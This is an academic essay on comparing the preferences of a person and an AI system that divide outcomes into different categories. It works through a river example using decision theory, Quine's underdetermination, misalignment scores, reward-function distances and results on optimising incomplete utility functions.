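# Comparing the preferences of agents that sort outcomes into different categories

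## Why preferences over different categories cannot be compared directly

Comparing two agents' preferences means checking whether they rank the same things in the same order. An agent is anything that weighs options and acts on them, such as a person, a company or an AI system. The usual tools come from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, and rest on the assumption that both agents are ranking the same things. That is often close enough to true for people, but an AI system may divide the world into categories that match no human distinction. A preference that a person states in human categories then cannot be expressed in the system's categories, and it is unclear what it would mean for the person and the system to agree.

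### Outcomes, cells and utilities

An *outcome* is a way things may turn out that an agent distinguishes from others. An agent's outcomes form a *partition*, which divides all the possibilities into categories, called *cells*, so that each possibility belongs to exactly one cell. One partition *refines* another if it differs only by splitting the other's cells. For example, "light rain, heavy rain, no rain" refines "rain, no rain". The less detailed partition is a *coarsening* of the finer one. *Ontology* is a broader term for all the states, objects and concepts an agent uses to model the world.

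A project to dredge a river or build a weir can leave the fish alive or dead and the water clear or murky, which makes four possible outcomes. A person who cares about the river distinguishes these outcomes only by whether the fish are alive, while an AI system that helps plan the project distinguishes them only by whether the water is clear. The person's cell "alive" includes both clear and murky water, and the AI's cell "clear" includes both living and dead fish, so neither partition refines the other. The finest partition that both agents can express in their own terms has a single cell, "the project ended", so it gives them no alternatives to rank.

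A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome. The person assigns 10 to living fish and 0 to dead fish, while the AI assigns 1 to clear water and 0 to murky water. An agent who is unsure how a project will end calculates its *expected utility* by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. A project with a 70% chance of living fish has an expected utility of 7 for the person. The agent prefers the project with the higher expected utility.

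These numbers come from an agent's preferences over lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. In a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, the chance of Cardiff is raised until the traveller finds the lottery exactly as attractive as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if they are 1 and 5, and both sets of numbers represent the same preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, a utility function represents them. This function is unique only up to a *positive affine transformation*, which means that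 replacing *u* with *a·u + b*, where *a* is greater than zero, leaves the preferences it represents unchanged.

So the person's 10 and 0 could equally be 1 and 0, or 110 and 100. Subtracting the AI's 1 from the person's 10 gives 9, but that number is meaningless, because multiplying the AI's utilities by a thousand changes none of its choices yet makes the difference −990. List (2002) states in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* that a comparison between two people's utilities is meaningful only if it holds under every rescaling that the theory permits. When each person's scale can be stretched and shifted separately, comparisons of levels and comparisons of gains and losses both fail this test.

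List allows such comparisons under an added assumption, such as a fixed link between utility and something observable. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom List discusses, would set everyone's best outcome at 1 and everyone's worst at 0 where utility means the satisfaction of preferences. In the river example, this changes the person's utilities to 1 and 0, which the AI's already are. The two agents now look identical, although one wants living fish and the other wants clear water. A common scale solves a different problem from that of comparing preferences over different categories.

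Two agents that share a list of outcomes agree completely if multiplying one agent's utility function by some positive number *a* and adding some number *b* gives the other's. This test is exact and needs no common scale. It cannot be applied to the river example because it requires the AI's utility for "alive", which is undefined.

### Values, probabilities, categories

Two members of a fishing club can both distinguish living fish from dead ones and still disagree. One may want the fish to live while the other considers them an invasive pest, in which case their values differ. Or they may have the same values but assign different probabilities. Suppose both want the fish to live, and both think the fish have a 50% chance of surviving if the river isn't dredged. If one thinks the chance is 90% with dredging and the other thinks it is 30%, the first will vote to dredge and the second will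 vote against it. A good survey of the riverbed might settle this disagreement, but not the one about pests.

The person and the AI have different categories, so there is no outcome on which their values or probabilities could differ. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) collects cases of this sort. A physicist in Aristotle's tradition and one in Newton's both speak of "motion", but the first means changes of quality and the second means the mechanics of projectiles. A young child watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a short glass and a tall one, and believes that the tall glass holds more because the child does not yet have the concept of volume. The child and the adult may then fail to agree on a fair split even if both want one. (The juice case is not purely a difference in categories, since the child is also wrong about a quantity.) Shared words can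 hide differences in categories. For example, the paper mentions an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves.

In practice the three kinds of disagreement run into one another. In the version of decision theory due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, the value of a broad category is an average over the narrower ways in which it could come true:

Des(*p*) = Σ Des(*pᵢ*) · P(*pᵢ* | *p*)

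Here Des is desirability, the *pᵢ* are the different ways for *p* to be true, and each is weighted by its probability given *p*. Suppose two anglers both value a river of living trout at 10, a river of living carp at 2 and a dead river at 0. The first thinks any surviving fish are trout with probability three quarters, and so values "fish alive" at 8. The second thinks that probability is one quarter, and so values it at 4. If they were offered a footpath, worth 6 to both, in exchange for the fish, the first would refuse and the second would accept. Anyone who asked them only about "fish alive" would record a difference in values, when they actually differ about how likely the surviving fish are to be trout.

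Decision theory has a rule about how finely an agent must divide outcomes. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an outcome must include every detail that matters to its evaluation. If lemonade is better on hot days, "I drink lemonade this weekend" is not specific enough, because it leaves out the weather. But the rule concerns what matters to one agent. The person does not care about the water, so "alive" and "dead" are specific enough for the person, while "clear" and "murky" are specific enough for the AI. Both lists satisfy the rule, even though neither is useful to the other agent.

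### A misalignment score and the river

Definitions of alignment between people and AI systems tend to begin from one list of issues that everybody shares. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, offer an unusually explicit one. They start with a population of agents, human or artificial, and a set of "problem areas". In each area an agent holds at most one goal and attaches a weight between 0 and 1 to the area. For every pair of goals the modeller supplies a number *c*, also between 0 and 1, for the probability that the two are incompatible. The misalignment of two agents in an area is then

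*c*(*g₁*, *g₂*) · √(*w₁* · *w₂*)

and the score for the population is the average of this over randomly drawn pairs of agents and over all the areas.

One example from Kierans and colleagues involves a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For groceries, their goals hardly conflict, and the score is 0.09. For household goods, the shopper wants to avoid impulse buying while the recommender tries to maximise the value of the basket, and the score is 0.42. The overall score is 0.26. The method works well for its intended purpose of showing how the same agents can be allies on one issue and opponents on another. But a modeller who already sees every distinction that matters supplies the areas, the goals and the conflict values.

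If the areas are instead "fish" and "water", the person has no goal about water and the AI has none about fish. Kierans and colleagues stipulate that lacking a goal creates no conflict, so *c* is 0 in both areas and the river pair scores 0, which they interpret as perfect alignment. Then a contractor proposes a chemical that would clear the water by killing the algae, but would also kill the fish. That outcome would be the best possible for the AI and the worst possible for the person.

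Kierans and colleagues allow that a missing goal might sometimes conflict with another agent's goal, for example when one agent wants to persuade the other, and they suggest entering a conflict value by hand in such cases. In their simulations, however, a missing goal has a weight of zero. The square root of zero times any number is zero, so the conflict value cannot change the score unless the modeller gives the person a positive weight on the clarity of the water, even though the person does not care about it.

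Merging the two areas into one, "the state of the river", works better because the goals "fish alive" and "water clear" can then conflict. How much they conflict depends on how often living fish and clear water occur together, and only someone who draws both distinctions can estimate that. Calculating the score therefore requires the comparison that the score was supposed to provide. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that problem areas are hard to define because an area may contain several smaller ones, areas may depend on one another, and the world has arbitrarily many states, of which only a few matter.

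The two agents can still be compared by their choices, because both can rank *projects*, each by the probabilities of its own outcomes. But the result depends heavily on which projects are available. If fish survive in exactly those projects that leave the water clear, the person and the AI always choose alike. If the algae-killing chemical is added to the options, their choices differ, even though neither agent's preferences have changed. A record of identical choices may therefore reflect only the projects offered so far.

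### Same predictions, different concepts

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the classic reason to doubt that two agents who both predict the world well must end up with the same categories. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) considered theories that contradict each other but have the same observable consequences. Swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory produces such a pair. The new theory contains claims about "electrons" that contradict the old one, yet no observation could tell the two apart. Quine did not count the new theory as a real rival, because swapping the two words back recovers the original. He asked whether our theory of the world must have rivals that no such redefinition of terms, "however devious", can reconcile with it, and he called that an open question.

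Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, proved that such rivals exist for every consistent theory that postulates infinitely many theoretical entities and whose axioms a mechanical procedure could list. The proof covers theories in a simple logical language and makes the idealised assumption that their terms divide cleanly into observational and theoretical ones. It holds under each of several definitions of "same observations" and "same theory" from the literature.

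If an AI's model differs from ours only in its words, so that its "electron" is our "molecule", a dictionary can translate every preference. But suppose the AI's model is truly different, and its utilities attach to the theoretical part, which explains the observations but isn't itself observed. Then there may be no translation under which the AI's preferences are about anything a person recognises, even if its predictions match the person's exactly. The same problem can arise within a single agent that replaces its model of the world, which the researcher Peter de Blanc named an ontological crisis.

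Asking the AI what it means might not help either. Rane and colleagues cite another of Quine's arguments, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", and the speaker's behaviour fits all three.

Johannesson's theorem establishes that rivals exist, but not that a system trained on the same world as ours will arrive at one. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) begin from Quine's problem and then list reasons to expect a good deal of convergence. Small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be hopeless if they had not already narrowed down what it could refer to. Neural networks contain much structure that people can interpret, and engineers have had success merging networks. Wentworth and Lorell conclude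 that shared concepts are largely the norm but are not guaranteed. That seems the right reading of the evidence, though it offers little reassurance if the exception is the concept on which a decision depends.

### What a definition of agreement would have to deliver

An online post, *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents*, divides the work of agreeing on values into two steps. In "ontology transmission", one agent conveys its objects and concepts to the other. In "value assignment", it then conveys how much each is worth. Rane and colleagues also defend putting concepts before values. In the river example, the AI would first learn to distinguish living fish from dead ones, and then learn that the person values them at 10 and 0. A commenter on the post objects that an agent who trusts such reports can be exploited, since the other side can misreport its values to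 get a better bargain. Once the AI can see fish, it also has to decide what its old liking for clear water implies about clear water with dead fish in it, which neither step covers.

A satisfactory definition of agreement must give the same result under any rescaling of either agent's utilities. When the agents use the same categories, it should reduce to the exact test for a shared list. It should ignore differences that are only in vocabulary, and it should not treat agents as having conflicting values when they differ only in their probabilities, as the anglers do. The river pair is a good test case. The definition should not class them as agreeing perfectly, since one chemical would put them in conflict, or as disagreeing totally, since they would make the same choices wherever fish live only in clear water.

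These demands conflict. To compare every pair of agents, a definition must assign a value to "fish alive, water murky" on behalf of a person who has never thought about the water, which adds something to that person's preferences. The definition must either make this addition openly and give a reason for the value it uses, or leave some pairs of agents uncompared.

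## Comparing two agents on a common refinement of their categories

To compare the person and the AI on the river, a modeller first needs a shared list of outcomes. The modeller can merge cells until both agents can express every distinction that remains, which gives the *common coarsening*, or split cells until the list contains every distinction that either agent draws, which gives the *common refinement*.

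Merging leaves the river pair with only one cell, "the project ended". The modeller links any two cells that share a possible outcome, however unlikely, then merges all the linked cells. Even if fish nearly always lived in clear water and died in murky water, one conceivable project that left living fish in murky water would be enough to merge all the cells.

A common coarsening with more than one cell can still be uninformative. Suppose two other agents have only the cells "fish alive" and "fish dead" in common, and both prefer living fish. Any two utility functions that rank two outcomes the same way are positive affine transformations of each other, so the exact test shows complete agreement even if the first agent would give up almost anything for the fish and the second almost nothing.

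### Four cells and a correlation

Splitting produces four cells: living fish in clear water, living fish in murky water, dead fish in clear water and dead fish in murky water. Neither agent has utilities for these, so the modeller must extend each utility function to them. The simplest method is to give each new cell the utility of the agent's original cell that contains it. Both cells with living fish then get the person's 10 for "alive", and both cells with clear water get the AI's 1 for "clear".

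A natural score for agreement is the correlation between the two sets of numbers, with each cell weighted by its probability:

*r* = Σ *wᵢ* (*uᵢ* − *ū*)(*vᵢ* − *v̄*) / (*σᵤ* · *σᵥ*)

Here *wᵢ* is the probability of cell *i*, *u* and *v* are the two agents' utilities, *ū* and *v̄* are their weighted averages, and *σᵤ* and *σᵥ* are their standard deviations. The score runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying one agent's utilities by a positive number changes the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, and adding a constant changes neither, so rescaling has no effect. The score is 1 exactly when the two utility functions are positive affine transformations of each other on every cell with some probability. It therefore matches the exact test for a shared list. (It has no value for an agent who is indifferent among all the cells, because the standard deviation is then zero.)

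| Cell | Person's utility | AI's utility | Weights: usually together | Weights: equal | Weights: usually apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alive, clear | 10 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| alive, murky | 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| dead, clear | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| dead, murky | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| **Correlation** | | | **0.8** | **0** | **−0.8** |

When living fish and clear water usually occur together, the person's average utility is 5 and the AI's is 0.5. The person's utility is always 5 away from its average and the AI's is always 0.5 away, so the product of the two deviations is 2.5 in cells that both agents like or both dislike, and −2.5 in the others. The cells where they agree have 90% of the probability, so the covariance is 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 2. Dividing by the product of the standard deviations, 5 × 0.5, gives a correlation of 0.8.

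### Whose probabilities?

All three weightings give the fish an even chance of living, which is the person's probability, and the water an even chance of being clear, which is the AI's. If *p* is the probability of living fish in clear water, the score is 4*p* − 1, and *p* can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The two agents' beliefs are therefore compatible with every score from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete agreement).

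A biologist could estimate the missing number from past projects, but the projects on offer can change. Suppose the 0.8 describes the projects so far. If contractors then use the algae-killing chemical in a third of all projects, leaving dead fish in clear water, the score falls to 0.35.

With equal weights, the score depends on how finely the modeller happens to divide the outcomes. A modeller who can tell trout, carp and perch apart only in clear water might split "alive, clear" into three cells, which makes six in all. Equal weights on the six cells give a score of 0.25 instead of 0, even though neither agent cares about the species. Weighting by probability avoids this, because the probabilities of the three new cells add up to that of the original cell.

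The best weights for predicting conflict are probably the frequencies that future projects will produce. But an AI that can devise new projects influences those frequencies, so a high score on existing projects may not last.

### Coarse values leave fine values open

Giving every outcome in the person's category "alive" the same utility treats the person as indifferent to whether the water is murky. This is correct only if the person has thought about murky water and doesn't mind it.

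Jeffrey's averaging rule shows how much room there is for other views. If 90% of the outcomes with living fish have clear water, the rule requires that

10 = 0.9 × (value of alive and clear) + 0.1 × (value of alive and murky).

Values of 10 and 10 satisfy this. Values of 11 and 1 also satisfy it, and describe someone who strongly prefers clear water. So do values of 0 and 100, which describe someone who prizes living fish in murky water but values living fish in clear water no more than dead ones. All three people value "alive" at 10 and "dead" at 0, so a survey about the fish would record the same preferences for all of them. But their correlations with the AI, using the weights that gave 0.8, are 0.8, 0.90 and −0.23.

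The difference affects choices when a project changes how often living fish have clear water. Suppose a weir would certainly keep the fish alive but leave the water clear only half the time. The three people value the weir at 10, 6 and 50. If the alternative were a footpath worth 8, the second person would choose the footpath and the others would choose the weir. An agent's preferences over its own categories therefore don't determine its preferences over a finer set, and the AI's value of 1 for "clear" raises the same problem.

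### Small worlds and grand worlds

Decision theorists encountered this difficulty with a single agent long before anyone considered it for two. In Savage's theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the agent weights the utility of each outcome by the probability of its state. Savage distinguished *grand-world* decisions, whose outcomes specify everything the agent cares about, from *small-world* decisions, whose outcomes are coarser.

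Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, uses health insurance to show how a small world can go wrong. Listing only an income for each combination of buying or not buying and good or poor health leaves out how health affects the value of money. The same income may be worth more to a sick person, who has to pay for help, or less, because illness spoils the enjoyment of money. To give each outcome a single value, the buyer would have to describe how much support to expect from friends, family and public services, among much else. Insurance may also make the buyer less careful, which violates Savage's requirement that the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act. Bradley thinks people can rarely give the description that Savage's theory needs.

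Savage was aware of these limits. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "preposterous" to use the theory where an agent cannot look before leaping, meaning where the agent cannot examine the implications of all possible future information in advance. (Binmore calls a setting that does allow this a small world, so the phrase has a somewhat different emphasis there.)

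Jeffrey's theory, with mathematical foundations by Ethan Bolker, does not need outcomes of maximal detail. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, attributes this to *partition invariance*, which means that the averaging rule holds for every way of dividing a proposition into mutually exclusive and exhaustive parts. The value of "alive" is the same whether the person divides "alive" by the state of the water, by the species of fish or by both. Joyce considers this property essential for any theory of the decisions that people actually face. In the river example, adding a distinction about water need not disturb the person's existing evaluation of the fish. But partition invariance cannot help the modeller choose an extension, since 10 and 10, 11 and 1, and 0 and 100 all satisfy the averaging rule.

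Jeffrey's theory brings a further complication for the correlation. Preferences alone determine less in this theory than they do when an agent ranks lotteries with known chances. Bolker proved that an agent's probabilities can shift towards the outcomes it likes, with a compensating change in the desirabilities, while every ranking stays the same:

P′(*X*) = P(*X*) · (1 + *c* · Des(*X*))

Des′(*X*) = Des(*X*) · (1 + *c*) / (1 + *c* · Des(*X*))

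On this scale, a proposition that is certain to be true has value 0, and *c* is any number that keeps 1 + *c* · Des(*X*) positive. The person can value living fish at 1 and dead fish at −1, with a probability of 0.5 for each. Setting *c* to 0.9 gives a second description, in which the person is 95% sure that the fish will live and values dead fish at −19. The two descriptions rank all four cells, and every combination of them, in the same way. But if the weights are the person's probabilities, the score changes from 0.8 to 0.50.

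Joyce addresses this kind of indeterminacy by separately constraining the agent's beliefs, asking which propositions the agent is more confident in as well as which it prefers. The correlation likewise requires probabilities established from something other than the agent's preferences. Otherwise, the score will vary with an arbitrary choice of *c*.

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when an agent can safely ignore the distinctions it doesn't draw. They compare an agent who considers only some propositions with a fully aware agent, and give two conditions under which the first agent's best choice remains part of the second agent's best plan. The first condition is that utility separates into a considered part *uᵣ* and an unconsidered part *uᵤ*:

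*u* = *uᵣ* + *uᵤ* + *k* · *uᵣ* · *uᵤ*

where *k* is a constant and both 1 + *k* · *uᵣ* and 1 + *k* · *uᵤ* are positive. The second is that the considered events are probabilistically independent of the unconsidered ones, although the agent can do without this if *k* is 0. Sums of money meet the first condition if the agent's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how rich it already is.

The river fails the first condition. In Grant and Quiggin's model, the unconsidered part of utility depends only on events and choices that the agent hasn't considered, but the person has considered dredging, which affects the water. If the person would care about the water after thinking about it, a choice that looked best for the fish may not be best overall.

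### Where the finer outcomes come from

The fully aware agent in Grant and Quiggin's model has a complete list of propositions, which they call the external viewpoint. An economist can write such a list for a model. Writing one for a person and an AI is harder, because the human modeller is in much the same position as the person. If the AI draws distinctions that no human draws, the modeller will leave them out. Binmore objects more generally that nobody can guess what future lists will look like in the large world of science. No one would say, for example, that Newton should have allowed for the possibility that speeds near that of light don't add in the ordinary way.

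Physics does not readily provide a neutral list. A complete physical description of the river would settle both whether the fish are alive and whether the water is clear, but neither agent has utilities over arrangements of particles, and working out which arrangements count as "alive" is itself a translation problem. It is also doubtful that there is only one such description, since Quine argued that rival theories can fit the same observations but posit different things. There may not be a finest list at all if propositions can always be divided further. Joyce derives unique probabilities from an agent's comparisons of confidence using a theorem by the mathematician Villegas, which assumes that any proposition with nonzero probability divides into less probable ones.

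The two agents could instead use whatever both can record, such as readings from cameras and water sensors. This makes the overlaps easy to count, but it leaves out anything an agent cares about that the instruments miss, such as fish dying outside the camera's view.

Pooling the distinctions that the two agents already draw seems the most workable option for cases like the river. The common refinement needs only those distinctions, not a complete description of the world. An engineer could give the AI a fish counter and show the person water samples. But learning a new distinction may change what an agent wants, and how to revise utilities when categories split is a separate subject. The agents might not need much pooling if the world has divisions that any capable learner would find, which is the idea behind natural latents.

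### Distances between reward functions

The most developed methods for comparing utility functions come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A *reward function* R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) assigns a number to each step in which action *a* takes the world from state *s* to state *s′*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *return* is the total reward it earns, with a discount factor *γ* reducing the weight of later rewards.

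Checking that a learned reward function produces good behaviour isn't enough. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a system that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The system goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

Comparing the functions directly raises a problem of its own, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. An engineer might add *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to every reward, where Φ assigns a number to each state. The additions cancel along the way, and what remains depends only on where the system started. Gleave and colleagues therefore remove this *potential shaping* before making any comparison, by computing

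C(R)(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + E[*γ*R(*s′*, *A*, *S′*) − R(*s*, *A*, *S′*) − *γ*R(*S*, *A*, *S′*)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states *S* and *S′* and a randomly drawn action *A*. Their distance, called EPIC, is then √((1 − *ρ*)/2), where *ρ* is the correlation between the two adjusted functions. It runs from 0 to 1. Correlations of 0.8, 0 and −0.8, as on the river, correspond to distances of 0.32, 0.71 and 0.95.

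EPIC needs weights too, and Gleave and colleagues call them the *coverage distribution*. They prove that if an agent follows the policy that is best for reward function B when A is the true one, it loses at most

16 · *K* · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − *γ*),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the true rewards, and *K* is large enough that neither agent's best policy produces any step more than *K* times as often as the coverage distribution does. This puts a price on choosing the wrong weights. If the coverage distribution gives a probability of 0.05 to the step that leaves dead fish in clear water, and the AI's best policy is certain to take that step, then *K* is at least 20 and the guarantee becomes at least twenty times weaker.

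Some of the steps that EPIC averages over may be physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function can be inaccurate on such steps because its training included nothing like them, and proposes a variant called DARD that accounts for how the environment behaves.

 

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, go further and fix the environment completely. Their distances also ignore any change to a reward function that leaves the expected reward of each action in each state the same. Two reward functions are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues also prove a bound in each direction. If the second reward function ranks policy *π₂* at least as high as *π₁*, then switching from *π₁* to *π₂* costs at most

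*U* · (range of returns under the first reward function) · distance,

where *U* is a constant, and for some pair of policies the cost is at least a smaller constant times the same product. A small distance is thus both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other measure with both properties can differ from theirs only within constant factors.

Gleave and colleagues showed that no distance can provide the lower bound in every environment, because an agent with the wrong goal loses nothing where its actions have no effect. STARC obtains the bound by measuring distance relative to one environment. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimates are less accurate in continuous environments. For a simulated robot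 arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two reward functions whose true distance was 0, although the method still ranked five reward functions in the expected order.

All these distances assume that both reward functions apply to the same states and actions. Gleave and colleagues treat the states and actions as known, even where the reward and the environment's dynamics are unknown. A modeller could apply EPIC or STARC to the river by using the four cells as states, but would first have to extend both agents' utilities to them. The theorems would then hold for the extended functions, but would not be evidence that the extension was right.

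A newer measure asks for less. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a person's ranking of *trajectories*, which are complete records of what happened, with the ranking that a reward function gives to the same trajectories. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

(*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X₀*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y₀*)),

where *P* is the number of pairs that both rank the same way, *Q* is the number that they rank in opposite ways, and *X₀* and *Y₀* are the numbers of pairs that only the reward function or only the person regards as tied. The person doesn't need a utility function, or even the same categories as the system.

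For example, a set of twenty past river projects might contain nine with living fish in clear water, nine with dead fish in murky water, one with living fish in murky water, and one with dead fish in clear water. The person and the AI agree on the order of 81 pairs and disagree on one. Each also ties 18 pairs that the other ranks. The coefficient is 80/100, or 0.8, the same as the correlation. However, the person is judging whole projects here and may turn out to mind murky water. The coefficient would then reflect the person's actual view, whereas the constant extension would have treated the person as indifferent to it.

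Muslimani and colleagues found that 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose well-performing reward functions 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient. However, its usefulness depends heavily on the sample of trajectories. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which used the coefficient to screen reward functions for a racing game, found that it predicted success reliably only above a certain number of preferences. The main experiments had collected only ten per round. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) recommends using the coefficient when the set of trajectories is sufficiently large and diverse.

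### Optimising a utility function that omits something

If an AI's utility is the same whether the fish live or die, its utility function omits an attribute the person cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that, under precisely stated conditions, pursuing such a function far enough can be arbitrarily bad for the person.

In the model, the world has *L* attributes, and the human's utility *U* rises continuously with each of them. A constraint C(*s*) ≤ 0 determines which states *s* are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing one attribute leaves less room to increase the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a substitute utility function that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them, and the robot increases it as far as the constraint allows.

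If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise an attribute that counts, so the state would not be final.

That need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm, meaning that for any level of utility *u*, however low, the robot will drive the human's utility down to *u* or below if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete substitute if and only if, for every *u*, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least *u* to the human is *compact* (here, closed and bounded). Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than *u*.

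Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that guarantee compactness. Utility and the constraint must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. As an attribute grows, the extra utility from it, divided by the room it uses, must never rise and must shrink towards zero. The room that each attribute uses must also never become negligible.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of the four can total at most 100, and the system sees only the first two. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and wellbeing at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts effort towards revenue and engagement, all four might pass through 5, which raises the total to 20. If the minimum for each is 0, revenue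 and engagement end at about 7.1 and the other two at 0, for a total of about 14.1. The designer gains at first and then loses, but the loss is limited because none of the four can fall below zero.

The theorem's conditions also matter for the river. If bottom-feeding fish stir up silt, fish and clarity compete, and an AI that cares only about clarity has a reason to remove the last fish for slightly clearer water. If the water can become as clear as possible without harming the fish, the theorem doesn't apply. We couldn't tell which case holds from a correlation of 0.8, because it describes typical outcomes and the theorem is about extreme ones.

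Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, so any gain in a suitably chosen substitute is a gain for the human. In the second, the human keeps updating the substitute to include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the room they use. This guarantees improvement as long as those attributes matter more than the rest, provided the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the updates.

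A side constraint to keep the fish alive works only if the AI can tell living fish from dead ones, which the river AI cannot do. Updating the substitute requires a human who knows how much each attribute matters. The human in the model knows this but cannot write it all down for the robot. A person who has never thought about the water does not know how much it matters, and would first have to form a preference about it.

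## What decision theory requires when an agent's categories change

A person who learns to tell clear water from murky has to decide how much the difference matters. Decision theorists call the set of distinctions an agent can draw at a given time its *awareness*. They have asked how an agent's preferences before its awareness grows should constrain its preferences afterwards. The standard rule for learning, *conditionalisation*, doesn't answer this question. Under this rule, an agent that learns that an event has occurred gives zero probability to everything incompatible with the event and scales up the rest in proportion. This only moves probability among possibilities the agent already recognises, and it leaves utilities unchanged.

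### Changing outcomes and states

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, extends Savage's theory to agents whose categories change. Acts still assign outcomes to states, but the outcomes and states the agent recognises depend on the *context*. Each outcome the agent recognises is a set of finer outcomes, and each state is a set of finer states. Dietrich calls these finer outcomes and states objective, and an observer who knew everything could describe them.

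Awareness can be limited in two ways. In Dietrich's example, a planner must decide where to build a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner's states are *coarse* if they include a tsunami but don't specify whether it comes from the east or the west. They are *non-exhaustive* if the planner hasn't thought of tsunamis at all.

An agent can *represent* an act only if all the objective possibilities within each state the agent distinguishes lead to the same outcome, as the agent categorises outcomes. Suppose that dredging keeps the fish alive if the summer is wet, and leaves the water clear if the silt settles. A person who distinguishes wet summers from dry ones and living fish from dead ones can represent dredging as "alive if wet, dead if dry". Suppose this person then learns to tell clear water from murky but has never thought about silt. A wet summer could now lead to either "alive,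 clear" or "alive, murky", so the person can no longer represent dredging. An agent that recognises new outcomes may therefore need to recognise new states to represent the same acts. Dietrich's model makes no predictions about acts that an agent cannot represent.

### Six axioms and three rules

Dietrich assumes that any set of outcomes the agent might recognise can occur alongside any set of states it might recognise. The axioms are then:

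1. In each context, the agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive.
2. The ranking of two acts depends only on the states in which their outcomes differ. If two acts have the same outcome whenever it doesn't rain, it makes no difference whether the agent recognises one kind of dry weather or seventeen.
3. An agent that prefers one outcome to another still prefers it given any event that matters to its choices.
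4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prizes, even if the agent has only just learned to distinguish those prizes.
5. In each context, the agent prefers some act to some other act.
6. There is a stock of events, such as sequences of coin tosses, that the agent can add to its states without disturbing its preferences. Acts that depend only on these events keep their ranking in every context. For any strict preference, the agent can divide all the possibilities into such events, each so improbable that changing an act's outcome on one of them doesn't overturn the preference.

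Dietrich proves that an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if it maximises expected utility in each context and revises its utilities and probabilities by three rules. The *utility rule* covers every outcome *x* that the agent recognises in both of two contexts:

U₂(*x*) = *a* · U₁(*x*) + *b*, with *a* greater than zero.

The *probability rule* covers every event *E* made up of states that the agent recognises in both contexts:

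P₂(*E*) = *k* · P₁(*E*), with *k* greater than zero.

Under the *chance rule*, some objective events keep the same probability in every context, and the agent can divide all the possibilities into such events with probabilities as small as we like. Dietrich interprets these probabilities as objective chances, like those of a fair coin. When there is only one context, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

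The utility rule follows mainly from axiom 2. If an agent's outcomes change but its states don't, axiom 2 implies that the agent still ranks acts that involve only the surviving outcomes in the same order. The old and new utility functions therefore represent the same preferences over those acts, so on the surviving outcomes they can differ only by a positive affine transformation.

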